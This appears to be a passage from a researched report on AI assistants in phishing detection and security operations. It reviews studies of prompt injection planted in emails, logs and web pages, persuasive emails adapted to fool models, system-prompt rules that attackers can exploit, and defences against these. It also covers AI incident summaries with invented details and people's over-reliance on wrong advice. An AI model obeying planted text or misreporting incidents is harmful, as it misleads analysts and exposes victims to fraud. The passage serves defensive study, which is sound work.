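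Few practitioners seem willing to let an AI handle incidents alone. Only five of the Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues studied described fully automatic incident handling. In one, a security chief had a system that could disconnect computers, run scans and disable suspicious accounts without waiting for a person. Of the 47 opinions about AI tools acting independently, 41 were negative, while 54 of the 64 opinions about their speed were positive. One person who was negative about speed said that correcting the AI took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with the incidents.

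### Writing the summary

At the end of an investigation, the analyst gives the assistant the notes and asks for a short account of what happened. Lawyers, auditors and affected staff may read only this account, and most of them can't check it against the logs.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI summarises security incidents at Google. Gemini 1.5 Flash used analysts' notes to summarise 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of phishing, malware, exposed passwords or keys, cloud break-ins and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Eighteen of the company's security analysts compared these summaries with the ones people had written at the time. Across 211 comparisons, they preferred the human version 61% of the time. The gap was widest for malware, at 79%.

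The analysts reported factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of the comparisons and in the human summary in only 4%. They reported details missing from the AI summary in 35%. Some of the AI's errors changed the account of what happened. One summary implied that security software had blocked the malware before it ran, when the first part had run and only the second had been stopped. Others used an internal codename as the name of the malware, presented a guess about how a key had leaked as fact, or claimed that a project's owner was improving security when the notes didn't mention it. One left out the reassuring detail that nobody appeared to have used an exposed key.

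The prompt may explain some of the omissions. Several analysts complained about missing technical details, but the prompt called for two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates. It doesn't explain the invented details, because it also included an instruction to stick to facts. The human summaries weren't always complete either. In 41% of the comparisons, analysts credited the AI version with better coverage.

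Kramer and colleagues then had 15 analysts write summaries, some from scratch and others by editing an AI draft. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. The analysts may have spent most of that time reading about an unfamiliar incident, which they wouldn't need to do if they had just investigated it. They found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts.

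Two other analysts compared the AI-assisted summaries with the originals 150 times, preferring the AI-assisted version in 77% of comparisons, the original in 11%, and neither in the rest. But people had written the originals during real incidents, perhaps in a hurry, while the AI-assisted versions came from a study whose instructions explained what a good summary should include. The analysts who edited the AI drafts had also written 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions. Comparing the AI-assisted versions with those would have been a fairer test of the AI's contribution, but the researchers used only the originals. Five of the analysts who did the editing thought that AI drafts led to better summaries, five thought that starting from scratch did, and three saw no difference.

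Gemini 1.5 Flash is now old, and a current model would probably make fewer of these errors. But even a newer model can't correct a mistake in the notes if it sees only the notes. If the analyst searched for the wrong web address and then noted that only one server had contacted the intruder's address, the summary will repeat that claim. Linking each claim in the summary to a log record would help the analyst catch invented details, but to check the search itself, the analyst has to go back to the original command.

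One of Google's analysts also worried about losing a check on the investigation. Writing the summary forced this analyst to step back from the details and make sure the investigation had answered every question and the story made sense from start to finish. In the accountant's case, someone who had to explain in their own words what happened between 02:33 and 03:41 would probably notice that they didn't know.

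## Evidence written by the attacker

Unlike a recipe writer, someone who writes a phishing email has a reason to mislead the assistant, because the fraud works only if the email passes as harmless. The attacker also chose every word the assistant will read.

Much of the evidence in a SOC contains text chosen by an attacker. In the accountant's case, the intruder chose the command, the web address and the program's name, and the company's logs recorded them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that security systems also log hostile requests from outside, including any text the sender puts in them, so an attacker can plant text without breaking in first. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how an outsider with no access to a SOC's assistant could use such text to get a serious incident closed or delayed.

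An attacker can reword a message until it looks harmless, plant instructions in it for the AI assistant, or exploit a rule the assistant uses to decide what to trust.

### Rewording the message

Hasan and colleagues chose phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all caught, and had GPT-4o polish the language without changing the requests. Of the 189 usable results, GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%), Claude 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 none. Grok-3 may simply flag emails more readily, since it also raised the most false alarms in their language test.

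The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but the highest rate for any attack in its tables is 12.7%. The only error rates near 40% are for false alarms on harmless translated emails, and those errors don't help a fraudster.

Even a low success rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, then over *n* attempts:

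chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With 20 attempts, that is 58% at GPT-4o's rate and 93% at Claude's. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that catches one version of an email will probably catch a similar one. But an attacker can learn from each failure.

*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) also found that rewording lowered detection for every model tested, although language models held up better than older filters. Chen and colleagues suggest judging an email by what it asks for instead of how it is worded, because rewriting changes the persuasive language but not the requested action. That should help, but an email may ask the reader only to view a document, with the request for a password on the linked page.

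### Emails adapted to the assistant

Fraudsters can use the same assistants as everyone else, so they can test an email before sending it. In AgentPhishing, the October 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, six models safely handled every phishing email from older collections. The harder test imitated fraudsters who test their emails. AI models wrote new emails and revised their approach based on how the target model reacted. The researchers excluded planted instructions, so the emails had to work by persuasion alone.

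Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash safely handled every email adapted to them. GPT-5.4 safely handled 45% of its emails, Kimi-K2.5 and Grok-4.20 17% each, and Qwen3.7-Plus none. Models that mishandled an email didn't always do what it asked. GPT-5.4 complied with 9% of the malicious requests, compared with 83% for Qwen. Gemini mishandled 4 of 11 emails adapted to Qwen, so its perfect score on its own emails doesn't show that it was immune.

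The researchers then developed a single approach for use against any model and tested it on nine others. Each model received the same 11 phishing emails and 9 harmless ones.

| Model | Phishing emails handled safely (of 11) | Malicious requests complied with (of 11) | Harmless emails reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0 | 2 |
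| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The scoring in the first column is again lenient, since archiving an email was enough to pass. The published precision implies that Claude Opus 4.8 reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from all 20 emails, including the 9 harmless ones. The second column is more informative, because complying with a request could do real damage. But with only 11 phishing emails, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

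Among the emails adapted to the first six models, those that presented the request as part of ongoing work got past the models somewhat more often, while those that appealed to urgency or authority did so less often. A calm, friendly tone is therefore poor evidence that an email is genuine.

### Planting instructions

Prompt injection means planting text in material that an AI reads, written so that the AI takes it as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives its instructions, the user's question and the suspicious message as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to obey. People may not notice the planted text. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) describes instructions hidden in a web page's code or displayed too faintly for visitors to see. Copying an email can also copy hidden text, so someone may paste in an instruction they have never seen.

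When Hasan and colleagues planted an instruction in 1,000 phishing emails, Grok-3 called 12.3% of them safe, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. The models might have missed some of these even without the instruction. They also added six kinds of instruction to 189 reworded emails, which seems to have backfired against Claude and GPT-4o. Claude's miss rate fell from 12.7% to 2.9%, and GPT-4o's from 4.2% to 1.1%. An order to call an email safe is itself suspicious, and may have helped the models recognize the phishing.

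Koide and colleagues had far more success with fake login pages. They made 2,000 pages imitating ten well-known brands, planted text in them, and asked four models whether each page was phishing. Without the planted text, the models recognised the pages as phishing every time. With it, the attack succeeded on 39.9% of pages against GPT-5 and 84.7% against Llama 4 Maverick. Any answer other than "phishing" counted as a success for the attacker, including a refusal or a garbled reply. That makes sense for an automatic filter, but a person who got a refusal would know that the check had failed.

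Planted text can also distort an account of an attack without producing a false verdict. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini invented log entries, 120 of them malicious in each test. False claims of authority got malicious entries labelled harmless 68% of the time, while direct orders to disregard earlier instructions never did. The most effective method for distorting summaries worked on 96% of them, typically by making the model omit the attack or play it down. By the paper's count, none of these summaries explicitly called the entry harmless, although the example it quotes does. A check that looked only for wrong labels would therefore miss most of the distorted summaries. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that readers may believe a false passage because the rest of the report is accurate.

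Attackers are already trying this on real targets. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the prompt injection they see in the wild aims to get a harmless verdict from an AI security tool. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Both reports come from companies that sell email protection, and an attempt does not show that the attack works. A researcher told IT Brew that in one week he saw a few dozen emails with harmless-looking text hidden in them to sway AI filters, but he had not seen the trick work. Microsoft (2026) searched email for hidden AI instructions and instead found ordinary phishing that used the same invisible characters to evade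 filters. In an undated article from the security company ReversingLabs, Steve Wilson says he has seen no evidence that prompt injection has become a routine, large-scale email attack.

### Exploiting the assistant's rules

A company that deploys an assistant usually gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that apply to every message. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested ten system prompts on 11 models. Under each prompt, every model saw 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing emails with real malicious links, and decided whether to proceed with the link or block it. This gave 220,000 decisions in total.

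GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails under one set of instructions and 97% under another. The instructions with the worst result merely described the model as an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays, a role a company might easily choose for a productivity tool. Telling the assistant to put security first reduced the average miss rate across all 11 models to 7%, but the models then blocked 57% of legitimate emails.

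Litvak also tried a more specific rule, instructing the models to rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. The models caught 84.6% of ordinary phishing this way. However, a fraudster who owns a domain can use it for both, and the models caught only 43.1% of the 73 such emails. They had caught 81.2% of the same emails when given minimal instructions instead of this rule, so the rule evidently led them to discount other warning signs. Litvak examined 281 of the misses in which the model had explained its decision at some length, and 98% cited the matching domains.

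The rule also led GPT-4o-mini to block 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked to a different domain, such as a colleague's message with a link to a shared document. A rule to trust any email that passes DMARC would be just as easy to exploit.

Revised instructions allowed the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the 73 emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail, which would make it useless as a filter.

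Litvak concludes that better instructions probably can't close the gap, partly because GPT-4o-mini let through nine of ten especially difficult emails. This is weak evidence, since Litvak chose those ten because they had already got past the model. Litvak's underlying argument is stronger because no instruction can supply facts that aren't in the email, such as the age of the sender's domain.

### What a misled assistant can do

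If a chatbot wrongly calls the courier text genuine, the woman can still open the courier's app before paying. An agent that makes the same mistake may act on it before anyone checks. An email agent could reply with a password, and a SOC agent could close the alert about the accountant's sign-in while the intruder was still active. In AgentPhishing, Qwen-Max complied with 10 of 11 malicious requests. The benchmark scored only its choices and draft replies, so nothing was sent.

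The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how useful a company's own AI tool can be to an intruder. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers used an engineer's compromised computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they began emptying the exchange's wallets with stolen credentials. Nothing in the account suggests that the attackers manipulated the tool with a deceptive message, so the case is a warning about the permissions such tools have rather than an example of prompt injection.

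### Defences

One defence is to separate the evidence from the instructions. Koide and colleagues put each web page's contents between unpredictable markers and told the model to treat everything inside only as evidence. They added an outside list of brands' real domains and a software check that the answer had the right format. The table compares a plain prompt with the full defence on the 2,000 artificial pages, altered copies of 25 real phishing sites, and 250 little-known legitimate sites.

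| Model | Attack success, artificial pages | Attack success, real phishing sites | False alarms, legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |

The defence worked well for GPT-5, but the attack still succeeded against Llama on nearly half of the real sites, and Gemma flagged a quarter of the legitimate ones, so a team can't assume a defence tested on one model will protect another. The planted text was also the same with and without the defence. An attacker who adapted to the defence, as the email writers in AgentPhishing adapted to their targets, might do better.

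Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence, which marked the untrusted text and limited the model to a few fixed answers, reduced average attack success from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average understates the risk because it includes attack methods that never worked, and an attacker would choose one that does. The most effective attack method still distorted 38% of summaries and got 33% of malicious entries labelled harmless. When the defence marked the text but didn't limit the answers, only 17% of malicious entries were labelled harmless, so adding a defence can make a particular attack more effective.

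A different approach is to check facts that the attacker didn't write. An assistant can look up a domain's age or compare a login page's address with a list of the bank's real ones, and a persuasive email can't change the result. Litvak recommends such lookups but didn't test them. In a SOC, the assistant could give more weight to data from the company's own systems, such as the time of a sign-in, than to a filename the intruder chose. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support a verdict of harmless, so that an analyst could see whether the attacker wrote them.

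Limited permissions reduce the damage when other defences fail. Pandey and Bhujang advise treating a model's output on serious alerts as advice, and not letting the model recommend inaction unless software can verify the evidence. A team could, for example, let an agent escalate alerts by itself but not close them. Planted text could then waste an analyst's time, but it couldn't make the agent close an alert. The team would lose much of the time that automatic closing saves, and a false "harmless" verdict could still mislead an analyst.

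## When people follow a wrong answer

An assistant's mistake usually does harm only when somebody acts on it. In the Microsoft trial, even professional analysts missed nearly half of the malicious emails that Bono had deliberately marked "harmless". Several studies have examined why people accept wrong answers and how often they resist them.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action researchers can observe. If the woman with the courier text pays because the assistant called the text genuine, she has relied on the assistant, even if she felt unsure. That counts as over-reliance only if the answer was wrong and she could have noticed or checked. She can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning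 because she dislikes chatbots.

A person who follows a wrong answer may still have had good reason to trust the assistant. An assistant that is right 95% of the time deserves some trust, and anyone who relies on it will sometimes follow its mistakes. An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can't distinguish a gullible person from a sensible one who relies on a generally good source, and it would give a perfect score to someone who rejected every answer.

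### How it happens

Over-reliance often starts when a person hands over the whole task. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, passing mental work to something outside your head, such as a shopping list. It is often sensible, but someone who pastes in a text before reading it properly has no opinion of their own to compare with the assistant's answer.

Liu, Zhou and their colleagues planted plausible errors in GPT-4's answers and had 77 people use it to do a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The people who let more of the errors into their finished work tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole passages and keep going back to the assistant. Some hesitated over an error, asked the assistant about it and then accepted it anyway. The same assistant answers the follow-up question, so asking one isn't an independent check, even if it feels like one. The experiment doesn't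 show that these habits caused people to miss the errors, and the time limit probably encouraged copying.

People also take fluent writing as a sign of competence. This is reasonable with human advisers, since somebody who doesn't understand email headers will often sound unsure when explaining them, but it works badly with a language model. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people use AI to get things done, that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident. An explanation can also make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. The review cites evidence that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while source citations and noticeable inconsistencies made them less likely to accept wrong answers.

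Blanchard and colleagues also separate doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. The woman might doubt the assistant but pay because the deadline is tonight, or she might try to check its answer by following the link in the text, which wouldn't verify anything. Most of the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly, so we often can't tell whether people who followed a wrong answer had doubted it.

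The third cause is a lack of feedback. A thief may wait weeks before using a stolen card number, and the victim may never connect the loss with the courier text. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear about the break-in months later, or not at all. If the assistant calls a dangerous text safe and the person happens to ignore it, the verdict looks right because nothing bad happens.

Even with perfect feedback, users would take time to discover the errors of an assistant that is usually right. If one in ten of its "safe" verdicts is wrong, and the errors are independent, the first five will all be correct for 59% of users.

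### The San Diego experiment

*The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California San Diego, is the most direct test with ordinary email users. The researchers recruited 295 people in the United States and showed each four emails in an imitation of Gmail. A control group of 155 judged the emails without help. The other 140 had a chatbot in the corner of the screen, which ran on GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT.

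The researchers chose the emails by testing the model beforehand. They wanted one malicious and one legitimate email that it judged correctly, and one of each that it got wrong.

| Email | Model's verdict in advance | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Netflix notice | Right | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Spam offering remote work | Wrong | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| Genuine story about a flooded bathroom | Right | 58.5% | 62.2% |
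| Genuine Amazon request | Wrong | 28.2% | 19.4% |

The chatbot had little effect on people's overall accuracy on these emails. They were right 70.8% of the time with it and 72.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaging the accuracy rates for the four emails gives slightly lower figures, 68.7% and 69.7%.

The chatbot changed how participants worked. All but two of the 140 asked it for a verdict, but they had been instructed to use it to classify the emails, so this isn't evidence of what people do without such an instruction. Some already had an opinion when they asked, and one of them thanked the chatbot for confirming it.

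The reasons people gave also differed between the groups, mainly for the Netflix email. In the chatbot group, 45% mentioned the sender's address and 32% mentioned the link, compared with 90% and 76% of the control group. The chatbot group was more likely to mention the general content (63% against 20%) or the request for information (39% against 12%). For the remote-work email, 5% of the chatbot group and 19% of the control group mentioned the sender. The paper reports no significant difference for that email, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size.

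Morales Flores and colleagues think people had probably offloaded the task to the chatbot. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure effort, and people may simply have repeated the chatbot's reasons. The change could still matter outside the experiment, because a sender's address or a link is easier to check than a suspicious tone.

The chatbot group also trusted chatbots more than their results justified. In this group, 86% trusted a chatbot to give accurate answers, compared with 55% of the control group. They reported learning something new from 37% of the emails, versus 19% for the control group, but they were no more accurate.

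None of this amounts to blind obedience. The model had misjudged the remote-work spam in advance, but 96.8% of the people with the chatbot still recognised it. But they may not have had to overrule the chatbot. For that email, 89% agreed with the chatbot's answers, so at least 85% both agreed with it and recognised the spam. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave most of them the right verdict this time.

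A wrong verdict from the chatbot may have misled a few people about the Amazon email. 81% of people misjudged it with the chatbot and 72% without, but this difference could also be chance. The email asked customers to reply with their card type and the last two digits of the card, so it was reasonable to be suspicious.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the malicious emails came from old public collections and used traditional tricks. The scoring was also lenient, because participants could choose several labels for an email and needed only one correct label to pass. The most serious limit is that nearly everybody recognised both malicious emails without help, which left little room for a chatbot to improve the results. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how people would respond if a chatbot wrongly called a really convincing fraud safe.

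### Routine questions and hard ones

If people follow an assistant most readily when they lack the knowledge to answer for themselves, the assistant should mislead them more on hard questions. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, looked for this pattern among 21 master's students with some background in security. Eleven did six security tasks without AI, and ten could use any AI model they liked.

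The group with AI did better on the routine tasks. Of that group, 88% recognized that one legitimate message was not phishing, compared with 18% of those without AI. The AI users also ranked passwords more accurately and gave fuller plans for dealing with phishing.

The evidence that AI misled the AI group on hard tasks is much weaker. The paper says they often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems or copies of data) to threats it does little to stop, but the published percentages show the opposite. All of the AI group matched redundancy to ransomware, which the paper considers a good choice, compared with 55% of the others. The only remaining evidence is one multiple-choice question on which several people in the AI group picked the wrong defence. Both groups did well on two of the other hard questions.

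Pekaric and colleagues also conclude that AI helps resilient people most. Among the ten people with AI, accuracy correlated strongly (0.86) with scores on a questionnaire about recovering from stress. But their questionnaire scores varied little, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. On the hard tasks, where resilience ought to matter most, the correlation was only 0.26 and could have been due to chance. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it can't establish the point at which AI assistance becomes harmful.

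The finding that AI made people's answers more alike may matter more for a security team. Some of the students working without AI suggested fingerprint sign-in or specific mail server settings, which the AI group didn't mention. If two analysts ask the same assistant about an alert, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had worked alone.

In another small study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged emails and 24 judged network traffic, each with and without an AI model. None of them was a professional analyst. With AI, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer network intrusions, and the benefit was greater on the network task, which was harder. But people accepted confident answers more readily, whether those answers were right or wrong. Each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with help, so we can't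 infer much from the size of the gains.

### A chatbot rigged to give bad advice

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when a security chatbot starts giving bad advice. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, set up a work laptop with the chatbot's help, completing five tasks on a real Windows system. For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model trained to give sound advice. Before the last two, the researchers secretly switched it to a model trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons.

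| Task | Bad advice | People who trusted it | People who distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run two or more antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open two ports that should stay closed | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

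People were most suspicious when they could see the danger, as with an unlocked screen. The advice to run two antivirus programs fooled more of them because two layers of protection sound better than one, although the programs can interfere with each other. One person who rejected this advice had learned elsewhere to run only one antivirus program.

Distrust didn't always stop people from following the advice. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but carried them out anyway, having no experience with firewalls. Another asked for reasons to use a simple password and found them unconvincing, but still made a password from the names of a person and a pet. The paper's counts of how often people followed the bad advice are inconsistent. One count is 16 of the 30 rigged tasks. In the other, eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some, which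 would make at least 20 tasks.

People also tended to trust the chatbot's recommendation for a setting when it correctly described where to find that setting. When they couldn't find a button, they lost confidence in the chatbot even if its advice was sound. Accurate directions are a poor test of the advice, because a chatbot can correctly describe where the screen-lock menu is and still recommend the wrong delay.

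A few people distrusted good advice. The honest chatbot correctly told one participant that the default firewall settings suit most users, and the participant found this unhelpful because it gave them nothing to set up. But the honest chatbot also made mistakes, such as recommending a 30-minute delay before the screen locked, so some of the distrust was deserved.

The set-up encouraged people to follow the chatbot's advice. For most tasks, their instructions were to act on it, the imaginary employer had supplied the chatbot, and they had no internet access. Someone who knew nothing about firewalls had no way to check the advice, so not every bad decision counts as over-reliance. At home, the same person could have looked it up, but might not have done so.

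### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

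In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, with secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some of the experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it changed their mind.

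| Person's confidence before the fifth conversation | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 22%) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low (about 22%) | No | 90% | 89% |
| High (95%), and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High (95%), and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, four consecutive wrong answers did not reduce the adviser's influence. In the last row of the table, the adviser with the bad record had slightly more influence, though that difference could be chance. When people saw the correct answers, they relied on the bad adviser much less.

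Feedback also made people easier to mislead. In the high-confidence test, the adviser always argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. Among people who had just seen it get four questions right, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. A good record is a sound reason to trust an adviser, but it also makes people more likely to accept its next mistake.

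Confidence gave people some protection against false answers. Across all four experiments, people who were only 50% sure of their answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

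People sometimes noticed a problem and followed the adviser anyway. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, after following it 61% of the time in the last conversation. They were unsure whether it was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so it may not have been the cause.

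The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When the adviser and the participant disagreed in the first conversation, the participant accepted the adviser's answer 83% of the time if it came from GPT-5 and 50% if it came from a human. So people trusted the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail.

Like the people in the table's second row, a person who asks an assistant about a strange text is unsure of the answer and unlikely to find out soon whether the advice was right. But the 89% is not an estimate of how many would believe a false "safe". Someone who is unsure may switch answers anyway, and Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%. Their advisers were also told to persuade, and participants earned nothing extra for being right and could not look anything up. The woman with the courier text, by contrast, has £1.99 and her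 card details at stake, and she can check the courier's app on her phone.

The instructions in the first experiment warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this was evidently not enough to keep them from following wrong answers.

### Whether expertise helps

Researchers studied the same problem, which they call automation bias, in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. People miss problems that an automatic aid fails to flag, and follow its advice when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that experts do this too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

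Later results suggest that expertise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label on a question about tutoring answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a larger gap on easy identification tasks, where US military cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. Training may not explain that gap, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and people who scored better in practice were not significantly less likely to follow the wrong advice.

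In one pathology experiment, medical experts changed their minds less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that they changed their answer to the main question in only 67 of 560 AI-assisted assessments of tissue samples. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts may have followed a higher share of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

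Automation bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their normal work, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Many of the studies that did find it paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This is only slightly reassuring for security teams, because Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task and false "harmless" verdicts still misled them.

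Having some expertise may also help less than being willing to think hard. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate to begin with, but no harder to talk out of their answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The self-rated experts were mostly students, so we can infer little from this about an analyst with ten years' experience.

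### Losing the ability to check

Checking an assistant's answer takes skill, and people may lose that skill if they stop using it. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic systems take over the ordinary work that keeps operators ready for emergencies. An analyst who no longer investigates routine alerts may be less able to recognise one that the assistant has misjudged.

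The best-known recent evidence that using AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

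The drop is large, but the study didn't assign patients at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled.

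Other experiments concern skills that people never acquire. *Brainrot* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help, which would explain part of this. How much people kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help.

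People can also learn from an AI model's help. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, people who had first used a model seemed to do better afterwards on their own. The test covered only a few emails in a single session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. The San Diego participants also thought they had learned something, but there was no sign of it in their accuracy.

None of these experiments measured whether security staff lose their skills after months of working with an assistant. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that staff may lose skills, and that automating entry-level work removes the tasks newcomers learn from. The concern is reasonable, because analysts traditionally start with the simple alerts that an agent is most likely to close. But many of those alerts are repetitive and may teach little after the first week.

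## Dividing the work between person and assistant

Resolving to be careful does little to stop people from accepting an assistant's wrong answers. A fixed procedure may help more, because it sets out in advance which tasks the assistant does and which checks the person does. Researchers have tested many steps that such a procedure could include, but mostly one at a time and outside security work.

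### One bank alert from start to finish

A man receives a text that appears to come from his bank. It reports a pending payment of £840 to a J. Mercer, whom he doesn't know, and gives a link to cancel it. Before opening an assistant, he should work out what the sender wants him to do and whether the message fits anything he has done today, so that he has his own opinion to compare with the assistant's answer.

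The assistant needs the full wording of the text, the sender's name or number, and the name of the site in the link. The man can capture all of these in a screenshot without opening the link. Ken Colburn, who runs a computer support company, advises readers of the US news site WTOP to delete their name, phone number, account number and email address first. The man should also remove the part of the link after the site name, because it may contain a code that identifies him, and he should never paste a login code. He can then add relevant facts that aren't in the text, for example that he banks there and has paid nobody today.

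Colburn suggests asking what the sender wants, what could happen, and which red flags the message contains. These questions are better than "Is this a scam?", but they ask only for evidence of fraud. The man could write, "Give me the strongest reasons to think this is genuine and the strongest reasons to think it is fraud. For each, quote the words it relies on and tell me how to check it without using anything in the message."

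Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of two-sided answer in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They had 80 people judge factual claims that were hard to verify, some of them with help from GPT-3.5. Arguments for and against each claim made people less likely to follow the model's mistakes than a one-sided explanation did. But people who saw both sides were no more accurate overall than those who just read relevant Wikipedia passages. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also cites experiments in which giving people reasons to doubt an AI's answer reduced over-reliance.

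A model asked to argue both sides of a question may produce nonsense for one of them. When Si and colleagues asked for a case against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, the model wrote that Neptune has 14 and that this contradicted the claim. The person using it should therefore give weight only to reasons they can check.

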